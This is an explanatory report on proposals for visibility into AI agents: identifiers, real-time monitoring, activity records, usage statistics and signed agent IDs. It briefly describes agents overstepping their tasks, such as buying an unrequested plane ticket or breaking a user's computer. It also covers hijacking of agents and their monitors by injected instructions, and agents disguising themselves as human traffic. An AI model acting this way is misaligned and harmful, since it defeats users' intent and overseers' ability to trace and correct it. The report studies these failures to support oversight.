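# Visibility into AI agents: identifiers, activity records and what they cost

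## What is visibility into AI agents, and why do researchers want it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision by acting in the world, for example through websites, payments or other software. A chatbot answers the person typing to it, while an agent can also buy something, send an email or give another agent work to do. Visibility into AI agents means information about who uses them, where, why and how. Since 2024, a group of researchers, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has proposed ways to get that information: identifiers that agents carry when they deal with others, automatic monitoring of what agents do, and stored records of their activity.

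Suppose a traveller asks a personal assistant agent to arrange a weekend away. The agent buys a flight for €400 and hands the hotel booking to another company's agent. If the flight is for the wrong week, or the hotel never receives the booking, the traveller, the airline and the bank will want to know which software acted, on whose instruction, and who owes whom money.

### The parties around an agent

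Even this small purchase involves many parties. The traveller is the user, who sets the goal. Developers build the system, some by training the underlying AI model and others by writing the code that connects it to tools and memory. The model provider is the company that develops the model and serves it to others. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent for users. It may be the model provider or a business customer, such as a travel start-up that pays for access to another company's model. A compute provider supplies the hardware. A counterparty is anyone the agent deals with, which here includes the airline, the bank and the hotel-booking agent.

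*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, shows how easily these parties can blame one another. In its hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have withheld the power to spend, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

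The founding papers do not all separate the roles in the same way. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which gave the proposal its name, uses "deployer" both for a company that serves a bare model and for one that serves a finished agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that one deployer may run a system for another, but leaves the matter for future work. A rule that "the deployer" must keep a record of the €400 purchase therefore does not settle whether the travel start-up or its model provider should keep it.

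An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, history and tools. If two travellers use the same product, a malicious web page may hijack one traveller's instance while the other's works normally.

### What the word covers

In their visibility paper, Chan and colleagues defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. For the flight, "where" is an airline's website and a card payment, "why" is the traveller's request, "how" includes the tools the agent called and whether anyone approved the payment, and "by whom" includes the traveller and the company running the assistant. They preferred "visibility" to "transparency" because they thought it was somewhat more common among regulators. They distinguished both from explainability, which concerns whether anyone can understand why a system produced a particular output. An engineer might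 trace the choice of airline through the model's internal computations and still not know whose card paid. A payment record could identify the card but wouldn't explain why the model chose that airline.

Visibility also differs from the transparency developers offer by publishing a system card, a document describing how they built and tested a system. The same card covers every copy of the system and, as Chan and colleagues point out in the IDs paper, it provides information about the system without identifying it or any instance of it. After testing, users and deployers retrain models on new material, connect them to new tools and give them new instructions. This is why the visibility paper concentrates on agents already in use, including those that a bank or a cloud company runs only for itself.

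### Three proposed measures

An identifier shows the other party in an interaction that an AI agent is involved and, in more specific versions, which agent. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to an airline's booking site. The airline could then refuse agents that lack some security guarantee, or take extra precautions with them. If a regulator received complaints about a series of fraudulent payments, it could use the identifier to find a deployer able to investigate the agent or shut it down. Further information, such as the deployer's name or past incidents, can accompany the identifier, though making any of it trustworthy is a separate technical problem.

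Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens. Software does most of the checking, since people could not keep up, and it can block an action or hold it for approval. This monitoring doesn't require storing any data. Chan and colleagues compare it with a moderation filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message without anyone keeping a log of the chat. The filter needs only the current message and a rule. Similarly, a deployer could compare each payment with a €300 limit, pause the €400 flight until the traveller confirms it, and then discard the details. This appeals to businesses that do not want a deployer holding their confidential material. Some cloud companies were already offering certain customers access to language models without logging, subject to live checks for abuse, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

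A monitor that has to decide immediately catches only what it can recognise immediately. This works for breaches of clear rules, such as using a forbidden tool, exceeding a spending cap or leaking card details. But the €300 limit would let through a €250 ticket to the wrong city. The monitor would also miss an assistant that repeatedly steered users towards an airline that paid the deployer a commission, because each purchase looks ordinary and the pattern appears only when months of purchases are compared. The visibility paper also suggests monitoring across many agents, for instance for prices that move together when agents collude. But detecting such correlations requires storing some data, if only running totals, so the promise of storing nothing becomes harder to keep the more a harm is spread across purchases or agents.

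Shavit and colleagues also note that using a second copy of the agent's model as the monitor may double the computing cost, while a smaller, cheaper monitor may miss things. Worse, a malicious instruction that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor that reads it, in which case nobody receives a warning.

Activity records are stored logs of selected inputs, outputs and actions. The deployer can in principle see everything that goes into and out of the agent, while the airline sees only the requests that reach it, so their records of the same purchase will differ. Records let an investigator reconstruct what happened and connect it with the user's choices, and they can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour for monitors to look for. But they come late. *AudAgent* (2025), which presents a tool for auditing how agents handle personal data, treats after-the-fact logs as insufficient because users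 need to spot privacy risks while they can still intervene. Monitoring and records each make up for the other's main weakness, so it is reasonable to propose both and to doubt that monitoring without storage can replace records altogether.

### Five risks and the information they call for

The 2024 paper bases its argument on five risks, all of which grow as people become less involved in the work. An agent may take several consequential actions before anyone notices, and its user no longer needs the skill that the task used to require.

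Malicious use is worrying because an agent able to carry out a complex scheme from start to finish would let people without the expertise run influence campaigns or, in the paper's more speculative cases, develop chemical and biological weapons. Judging the danger requires information about how people use agents and which outside systems the agents interact with. After a crime, investigators also need some way to find the user.

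Harm from overreliance develops more slowly. People may give legal or financial work to agents because human professionals are slower and more expensive, then miss the agents' mistakes because they lack the professionals' knowledge. Once a company or government office depends on an agent, stopping it may be more disruptive than putting up with its faults. Chan and colleagues want to know how far society relies on agents and whether the agents' performance justifies it.

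Some effects of AI agents are delayed and spread out. The paper's example is an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, makes the final decision and later assesses the people it hired. A bias in such an agent could go unnoticed at any one firm and become apparent only across many firms, perhaps years later. Finding it requires tracking agent use over the long term across many areas of the economy.

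Agents can also cause damage together that none would cause alone. In the flash crash of 2010, automated trading programs fell into a destabilising feedback loop. Agents built on the same model may also share its weaknesses. Detecting these problems requires knowing which agents interacted with each other, because information about single agents will not reveal them.

Finally, an agent may start sub-agents to do parts of its task. Each sub-agent can also fail or be attacked, and stopping the first agent may leave the others running. The paper calls for information on how often agents create sub-agents and what the sub-agents do. It noted in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created one. The hotel booking in the running example is a related but harder case, because the second agent belongs to another company and the traveller's deployer may have no power to switch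 it off.

These needs require different kinds of information, so a reason to collect one kind does not justify collecting another. Catching a fraudster takes a name, whereas measuring reliance or hiring bias mostly takes counts. The evidence for the risks is also uneven. In early 2024 the list was largely a forecast, and the paper acknowledged that agents still struggled with simple tasks. A year later, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cited real failures. One agent with remote access to its user's machine made changes that left the computer unusable, and security testers extracted sensitive information from Microsoft's 365 Copilot by emailing it malicious instructions. Both cases involve a single agent, so they do not directly support the worries about hiring across an economy or chain reactions between agents.

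### The argument from human delegation

Another argument for visibility, which depends less on forecasting, is that people who delegate already watch those who act for them. Employers supervise staff and review their performance. Shareholders rely on audits, company reports and meetings, and can sometimes dismiss management. Citizens request government documents, read public reports and then vote. Chan and colleagues reason that if agents take over work that people used to do, those who govern agents will need comparable means of oversight.

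Economists study this in principal-agent theory, where a principal hands a task to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies both the theory and the American law of agency to AI. Under that law, a human agent must make reasonable efforts to tell the principal facts the principal would want to know. Agents may appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal. By that standard, the assistant should not have passed on the hotel booking without some sign that the traveller agreed, and it should at least have told the traveller. Kolt offers these rules as guidance for design and regulation and does not claim that they already bind software.

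Kolt is equally interested in where the comparison with human agents fails. Bonuses and penalties work on people because people care about money and reputation, but an AI agent may not care about either. Human agents often fail their principals out of self-interest, while AI agents often fail because they cannot do the task. People cannot keep up with software that works at superhuman speed, so other AI systems with the same vulnerabilities would have to do much of the monitoring. However, developers can design an AI agent to automatically record its own work in detail, which human agents do not do.

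In the human examples, employers watch their own staff and shareholders their own managers. This supports giving the traveller a record of what the assistant did, but does little to support giving one to the airline, the bank or the state, since the assistant wasn't acting for any of them. Citizens also have a right to inspect their government, but visibility measures could do the reverse and let a government inspect a citizen's agent. For outsiders, the closer precedent is the regulation of risky activity. For instance, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders above a certain size, as the visibility paper mentions. Any sensible threshold for agents would probably exclude a €400 flight.

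Users seem to want records for themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions for AI assistants, 57.9% of survey respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs. Practitioners read logs as part of their work, so ordinary travellers may be less keen. One respondent instead wanted agents confined to selected folders and tools, so that nobody would have to watch them constantly.

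### What the proposal did not claim

Chan and colleagues asked for more study of the three measures, and of ways to reduce their effects on privacy and the concentration of power, rather than immediate implementation. They described designs ranging from light to intrusive and left open how far the law should require any of them. The IDs paper recommends "limited experimentation", chiefly where agents move money or contact real people, and says services should still admit agents without IDs. Both papers deal mainly with agents that companies run for others. When people run agents on their own hardware, no separate deployer is there to attach an identifier or keep a log.

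The researchers also did not think information alone would be enough. People harmed by agents may understand what happened but have no power to intervene. Chan's blog post *Visibility into AI Agents*, which summarises the paper, adds that widespread measures would generate a great deal of data, and that delay in acting on it could be harmful. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public artifacts from agent research and engineering, such as benchmarks and technical notes, and found monitoring or activity traces clearly present in 37 and partly present in 23. Yet knowing that an agent called outside software does not establish who authorised the call, whether anyone checked the result, or what happens if someone disputes it. A complete record of the €400 purchase would prove that the assistant made it, but the refund would still depend on the airline's terms, the bank's rules and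 somebody with a duty to respond.

### From 2023 to the present

This work goes back to *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023). They treated a system as more agentic the more it works out how to reach a goal on its own, affects the world without a human intermediary, behaves as if it were pursuing an objective, and plans over long periods. They also insisted that calling software an agent does not shift responsibility away from people. In December 2023, OpenAI's white paper suggested a ledger of actions for the user to read and a unique identifier for each agent instance. The identifier would be similar to a business registration and optional in many circumstances. The two papers of 2024 turned these suggestions into a research programme.

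*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiers as part of a larger family of shared systems. These include identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company, though the link need not be public, and rollbacks, which undo what an agent has done. Ezell and colleagues argued that public data cannot explain most agent incidents because it leaves out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning, and they proposed what records companies should keep for investigators. By August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, listed two controls as "foundational": logs of the full chain of execution, and IDs specific enough to tell one instance of an agent from another. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, already requires the logging.

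## What is known about how agents are used?

Researchers have argued for visibility into AI agents because lawmakers need to know what people do with agents in order to regulate them. The researchers say rules should address the harms that agents cause or are likely to cause. Tests before release do not show how people will use an agent, and the companies that run agents have usage data but little incentive to share it. The researchers therefore conclude that governments should require some disclosure first and decide afterwards what else to require.

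### The argument, premise by premise

Few dispute that rules should rest on evidence, but people disagree about what counts as evidence. In 2024, seventeen researchers including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li wrote that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harms. Under that broader definition, a regulator could act on a simulation in which hijacked travel assistants drain users' accounts, before it happens to real users.

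*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues against relying on tests, because risks arise from real use, which depends on how people and institutions respond to a system and which tools they connect to it. A developer can test whether the travel assistant picks the right dates, but not how many travellers will approve the €400 payment without reading it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such a measurement of user behaviour for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%.

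Stein and colleagues also list reasons for companies to keep such data to themselves. Usage figures by sector or region could show competitors where the market has gaps. Business customers expect confidentiality from their suppliers. A company that must report misuse may not look as hard for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that lawyers warn companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

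These reasons better explain why companies disclose selectively than why they would disclose nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish detailed usage studies, but they choose what to count and when to publish. Regulators who depend on such studies also risk information capture, in which regulated companies can gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this risk, drawing on earlier research.

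Stein and colleagues want governments to collect three kinds of information: which industries and applications use a model, what people do with those applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Linking this information would let a regulator compare, for example, the number of mistaken payments with the total number agents made. Governments could begin with voluntary requests, though these favour information from companies on good terms with them. Laws can also compel disclosure. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, for instance, already lets the national statistics office require businesses to supply data.

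The EU's AI Act includes duties to monitor systems after release and report serious incidents. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act suits agents. It relies on disclosure by providers and on intermittent oversight, but an agent may act continuously, and several companies may share responsibility for it. The EU has also postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

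### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined how much an outsider can learn about leading agents. From 95 candidates, they selected 30 that work with limited supervision, perform general tasks and need no programming skill to set up. Each also had to attract substantial public interest or come from a large or otherwise significant developer. The 30 included 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business work. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields about each agent, using public documents, demonstrations and developers' corrections. At least one other researcher reviewed every entry. The results are current as of December 31, 2025.

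Of the 1,350 fields, 227 were empty. Safety had much larger gaps, with no public information found for 135 of 240 fields. Business platforms lacked 66% of their safety information, and chat products lacked 44%. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the others, developers published evaluations of the underlying model or nothing.

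An empty field means the researchers found no public information, so a company may have done safety work that it kept private. The researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 made substantive comments. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition, covered 67 systems and found public information about external safety evaluations for six. The selection criteria changed too much between editions for a comparison to show whether disclosure improved. Neither edition measures what people do with agents.

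### How agents present themselves to websites

An airline might try to fill that gap by counting the agents that visit its booking site, but agents can be hard to identify. A browser normally sends a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents had published stable strings and network address ranges that a website could check. Six explicitly used strings resembling Chrome's, together with home or local network addresses, which made their visits look like human traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

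The researchers also found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose AI involvement by default. They conclude that most agents do not tell users or third parties by default that they are AI. The missing documentation makes this likely but does not prove it for each product. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to their customers, so the traveller might depend on the travel start-up to say that a hotel's representative is software.

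Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated visitors should avoid. Developers of six agents promise that their crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, respect it. Agents carrying out a user's task often ignore it. Perplexity defends this by comparing its assistant to a human assistant, while Browser Use advertises an agent that browses "like a human" and gets past systems designed to stop bots. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent, and the dispute reached court in 2025. As long as developers disagree about whether agents should be recognisable, a website's traffic figures will miss an unknown number of them.

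### What the usage data show

Some researchers count the tools available to agents instead. Many agents connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. Programmers use it to publish small programs, called servers, that offer tools for tasks such as sending an email or making a payment. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. A language model classified the tools, and human experts checked samples.

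Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Software development and other computing work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This count was useful to the Bank of England, which worked with the institute on the monitoring and wanted early signs of agents entering the payment system.

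But downloads are a rough measure of use. A programmer may install a payment tool and never pay for anything, while a service that hosts its tools remotely may have many users and no downloads. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download figures, and had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. The method also reveals little about tools that control a whole browser, since the same tool can buy a €400 flight or open a news page. These general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. If agents start building tools as they need them, public registries will lose most of their value as evidence.

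Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its API, the interface businesses use to connect their own software to its models. Nearly half concerned software engineering. Its model Claude classified each call and judged that 73% had some human involvement and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure for human involvement is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

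Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session. If the travel assistant ran on Claude, the company might see the flight search and the payment without knowing that they belonged together. It also cannot tell whether a customer's software carried out a payment or only simulated it, or whether a person approved it later. Because the sample consists of individual requests, agents that take many small steps count for more than those that finish a job in a few.

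Anthropic sees complete sessions in Claude Code. A later study by the company used about 400,000 of them, from some 235,000 people, but Claude Code is used mostly for programming. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) explained that Claude Code splits a job into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as different tasks. A higher task count therefore does not necessarily mean more jobs.

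OpenAI has published comparable figures for Codex, its agent for programming and other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's weekly active users increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Of the people who used either ChatGPT or Codex over 28 days, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts. But the few personal users were so active that Codex produced 16.5% of all the output generated for personal accounts. A regulator who counted only users would therefore underestimate how much agents are used.

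All the researchers on that study were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and they could observe only OpenAI's products. Their line between chatbot and agent is also approximate. Counting only Codex leaves out some agent work in ChatGPT, which used an external tool in 21.9% of its turns in the week before June 11, 2026.

Estimates of how agents are used vary greatly by source. In Stein's comparison, computing and mathematical work made up 92% of tool downloads and 52% of Claude API use, but only 30% of queries to Perplexity's Comet. The studies count different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Anyone relying on downloads alone would miss much of what consumers do with browser agents, including booking travel. The studies also don't measure harm, so a regulator would still need evidence from incidents to judge which uses cause damage.

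### Waiting for enough evidence

The data are so patchy that a demand for evidence could become a reason to postpone regulation indefinitely. Casper and colleagues compare some current appeals for evidence with earlier debates about tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries called for more research to delay action. They also note that researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. A long period of successful operation may provide little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

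Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it strengthens the case for requiring documentation. They propose 15 process rules, including registration of advanced systems, incident reports and regular reports on use after release. Of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed, only the EU had adopted a requirement for reports on use by February 2025.

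Companies may fear that these reports will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that lawmakers would then be acting on what they had learned, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. This reply is convincing for reports about a company's own products, but less so for visibility measures that affect users. A record of the traveller's purchases reduces the traveller's privacy, and if airlines turn away agents without identifiers, the traveller has less choice of software. These losses are not necessarily small just because the requirement is described as a process rule.

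Disclosure does not guarantee that anyone will act, either. A government could collect reports for years and keep asking for more. Bommasani and colleagues suggested preparing a blueprint of policy responses for different social conditions, but Casper and colleagues considered the proposal too vague. Stein made a more concrete suggestion for finance, which was to work out in advance what concentration of agent transfers would threaten financial stability and to add safeguards if transfers reached that level. Setting such a threshold would require judgement, but it would give the data collection an end point.

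### Would statistics be enough?

Another objection is that regulators need evidence but do not need an identifier for every instance. None of the usage studies required such an identifier, which supports this objection. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that a survey may be enough to estimate how many people use AI. Providers can also report totals by sector, region or type of task, using methods that prevent people from reading individual messages. Of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues propose, the closest to an agent identifier is a label on AI-generated content.

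Stein points out that surveys often fail to distinguish agents from chatbots. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, which could mean anything from a brief trial to a system handling thousands of payments. Staufer and colleagues cite this survey with a warning about hype and conflicts of interest. But surveys can provide information that usage data cannot. Anthropic added one to its June 2026 Economic Index because it had lacked visibility into Claude's effects outside user sessions.

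Filling some gaps requires more than totals, but usually not a lasting identifier. A provider could study whole tasks by giving related requests a shared number that expires when the task ends. Sites could count agents on the web by using a marker that is the same for every agent. Studying how agents from different companies affect one another would require linking some of their records, but a sample might be enough.

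Investigating a particular event is different, because somebody has to find the instance involved. An instance identifier is then meant to establish responsibility, and its supporters have to show that tracing would help. If the traveller disputes the €400 charge, a general marker will confirm only that some agent bought the ticket.

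## How would an agent prove which agent it is?

To trace the €400 purchase to one instance, the airline would need a label that is unique to that instance and that the airline can check. Chan and colleagues proposed such a label in their 2024 paper on IDs for AI systems. Their ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string that refers to one instance, and attributes, which are any further information that might help someone dealing with that instance. The ID can contain the attributes or link to them.

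The paper compares an agent's ID to the tail number on an aircraft. A tail number identifies one Boeing 747 and links to that plane's maintenance and incident history, but it can also link to information about every 747. An agent's ID could likewise link to incidents involving that instance, its user, its version of the product or all versions.

The ID identifies an instance rather than a model, so the airline can block one hijacked assistant without blocking the product's other users. The paper defines an instance as a user and a history of interaction, roughly one chat session.

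### Why existing labels are not enough

An airline already receives several kinds of label when software visits its site. Many services give each customer an API token, a secret string that the customer's software sends with every request. The token identifies a user or a device, so two agents working for the same traveller may share one. The airline's token also has no connection with the hotel's, so if a hijacked assistant abused both sites, neither could tell from the tokens that they were dealing with the same instance. OAuth, the standard behind "log in with Google" buttons, produces tokens with the same limitations. User accounts distinguish between users, but not between two agents acting for the same user.

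An IP address, the number that routes traffic to a machine, may change during a task, and several people may share it. An agent can send its name with each request, but an attacker can copy the name. Watermarks mark a picture or text as AI-generated without identifying the system that made it, although a watermark could carry an ID. A system card describes every copy of a product, so it can't distinguish one copy from another.

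### IDs, identity binding and certification

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues distinguish agent IDs, identity binding and certification. An agent ID establishes which instance acted. Identity binding checks who a person or company is and links them to the agent or its actions. The paper's analogy is a car's licence plate, which anyone can read, but finding the driver requires a registry, and access to the registry can be restricted. A certification is a claim about an instance, for example that it can use only certain tools or that it deletes sensitive information after use.

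An airline could recognise a returning instance of an agent without knowing whose it is. It could also know that a registered company is responsible for an agent without knowing which of the company's thousands of running copies made the request. Neither fact would show that the agent is safe. A safety certificate might, but the airline would need an identifier to confirm that the certificate belonged to that agent. An agent ID can hold all this information.

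*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a legal paper, draws a related distinction between "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity links an AI system's actions to a human. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the unit itself. The paper classes the 2024 proposal among those that could supply thin identity but not thick.

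To explain the difference, Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves, so Betty has no reason to behave well unless she cares about Anna. Similarly, if seventeen copies of an assistant pursue one shared goal, suspending one copy may achieve little. Arbel and colleagues would have AI systems act through human-owned corporations that hold their own assets. They predict that the systems in charge would share control only with systems that had the same goals. Whether that happens depends on how future agents respond to incentives. The traveller's dispute requires only thin identity, because a company has to pay the refund whatever the assistant's goals are.

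### A sample ID

The 2024 proposal leaves the choice of attributes open. A fairly full ID for the assistant that buys the flight might look like this:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| System identifier | trip-assistant-v12 | Shared by every copy of this version |
| Instance identifier | 8c41f7 | Refers only to this traveller's running copy |
| Deployer | The travel start-up, with a contact for urgent reports | Lets the airline report a fault |
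| System card | Links to the start-up's card and to the model provider's ID | Gives test results and known limits |
| Incidents | Link to a database of past incidents | Helps the airline decide on precautions |
| Related instances | Parent: none. Sub-agents: none | Helps investigators follow a divided task |
| Certification | An auditor's statement that payments above €300 need the user's approval, with an expiry date | Supports trust in the payment |
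| User reference | A code that only the deployer can match to an account | Allows tracing without showing the airline a name |
| Signature | The deployer's digital signature over the other fields | Lets the airline detect forgery |

Chan and colleagues tentatively recommended only a two-part identifier like the one above, the system card, the incident database and the links to related instances. They thought a user identifier might be appropriate only where the stakes are high, which would probably exclude a €400 flight. The deployer could also show different fields to different parties. For example, the airline might learn that the assistant's instructions contain no known attack without seeing the instructions.

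The assistant's software would send the ID with each request to the airline, and the traveller could open it from an icon in the chat window. According to the paper, services should also pass IDs on. A bank handling the payment, for instance, should give the airline the assistant's ID.

### Reloads, copies and memory

People can pause, copy and combine software, so the deployer needs rules for deciding when an old instance has become a new one. Chan and colleagues argue that an ID should lead to whatever part of the past still affects the agent's behaviour.

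Suppose the traveller closes the app after comparing flights and reopens the same conversation the next day. The paper suggests keeping the ID, because earlier messages and incidents are still relevant to what the assistant will do. A deployer that issues a new ID instead should link it to the old one.

The answer changes if the traveller asks the assistant to regenerate a reply and then continues both conversations, one from a reply proposing a Friday flight and the other from a reply proposing a Saturday flight. Each branch gets its own ID, linked to the conversation before the split, because neither branch affects the other unless they interact or use something shared, such as the traveller's bank account.

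Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new examples, can change how every copy behaves. If the start-up fine-tunes its assistant on old bookings, the system half of the identifier changes and links back to the original. The same happens when a deployer replaces the underlying model, so ChatGPT running on GPT-4 is a different system from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5.

A composite combines several instances. For example, two travellers' assistants might debate an itinerary and return a single plan to both travellers. The composite gets a new ID linked to the IDs of its parts, because each assistant can continue separately.

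These rules work only where the deployer can see what is happening. It knows when a user presses a "new chat" button, but it may not know when a user's own program combines answers from two of the deployer's instances, or when someone pastes an old conversation into a new window. Comparing users' inputs for similarities would catch some of these cases, but the paper describes such invasive methods as potentially appropriate only in high-stakes domains.

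Lasting memory is the least settled case. The paper's basic definition of an instance ignores memory, so an assistant that still remembers the traveller's preferences from March could get a new ID with every chat in November. If an assistant had a malicious instruction stored in its memory, a new ID could also separate it from its incident history. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, includes memory and available tools in the definition and compares an instance to a running program on a computer. This works for one assistant with one memory, but the traveller may have two chats open that both write to the same memory. By the reasoning used for branches, the chats should have separate IDs, but those IDs would also need to be linked because each chat can change how the other behaves.

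### Checking an ID

An ID is of little use to the airline if anyone can fake it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks and suggest an existing technology to counter each, as illustrations rather than a finished design.

In the first attack, someone alters the ID on its way to the airline, perhaps replacing the link to past incidents with a link to an empty page. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol used for "https" web addresses, prevents this by encrypting the connection and letting the receiving computer detect any change made in transit.

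An attacker could also invent an ID and claim that the travel start-up had issued it. The start-up can guard against this by adding a digital signature to each ID. It keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. Its software computes the signature from the private key and the contents of the ID, and the airline checks the signature with the public key. Nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes, and changing a single character of the ID makes the check fail.

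The airline still has to know that the public key belongs to the start-up. Websites solve this problem with HTTPS certificates. A certificate authority verifies the website owner's identity and issues a certificate, and browsers warn visitors when a site's certificate is invalid. A trusted third party could vouch for deployers' keys in a similar way. But an online shop's certificate shows only that visitors have reached the right domain, not that the shop is honest, and the same limit applies to agents.

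In the remaining attack, an attacker's agent copies the genuine ID of the traveller's assistant, including the signature, which is still valid because the ID hasn't changed. To prevent this, the deployer has to bind the ID to what the instance sends. It could sign the ID and the purchase request together, so that the signature would be invalid if someone attached the ID to a different request. C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other content came from, already binds these records to the content.

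Even then, the airline depends on the deployer to give each instance its own ID. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and technologies, points out that an operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent under one credential. Special hardware can tie a credential to a protected area of a particular processor. This makes copying harder, but operators can reproduce the protected area on other machines.

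### What a valid signature does not prove

All these checks verify only where an ID came from, so the attributes it lists may still be wrong. OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4, but as of April 2024 it had not updated the system card since the first release. A correctly signed ID that linked to that card would have given the airline outdated information.

Issuers may also be careless or dishonest. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often made none of the checks it claimed to make. Chan and colleagues cite 2009 research that found the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites it did not. For agents, they suggest overseeing the certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work.

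An agent with a genuine ID and an honest issuer can still misbehave. If a web page contains hidden instructions to buy a more expensive ticket, the assistant may obey them, and its credentials will still be valid. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as authenticating the container but not the content. An operator can also give an agent's credentials to a simple script (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026), so a valid signature does not prove that an AI model is involved.

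If an attacker's agent impersonates the traveller's, an investigator who trusts the ID may accuse the traveller, who may lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore say that an ID should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation, or be treated as conclusive.

### Signed web requests

Since the 2024 proposal, engineers have begun to use similar cryptography in Web Bot Auth, a method for automated visitors to sign their requests to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the details. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites and delivers their pages, and Major works at Google. On September 1, 2026, their document became a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, but it is not yet a finished standard.

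The company behind an agent publishes its public keys at a web address. When the agent contacts the airline, it adds three headers, which are lines of information sent with a web request. One contains a signature, another lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and the third gives the web address of the keys. The airline's server fetches the keys, checks the signature and stores the keys for later visits. The airline and the company need no prior arrangement, and the check works whatever IP address the agent uses.

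The identifier in Web Bot Auth is the web address where the company publishes its keys, so the airline can't tell apart instances that give the same address. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, likens the method to a "passport for agents", although a passport identifies only one person. A company with two agent products can use separate keys and addresses for them, so the method can distinguish products as well as companies.

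A company could in theory set up an address for each instance, but the draft discourages this. Meunier and Major advise tying keys to a role, company or automated service instead of a person, and avoiding long-lived unique key identifiers unless strictly necessary, because websites could use them to track people. If the travel start-up followed this advice, the airline would learn that the start-up's assistant had bought the ticket, but not which traveller's copy of it had done so.

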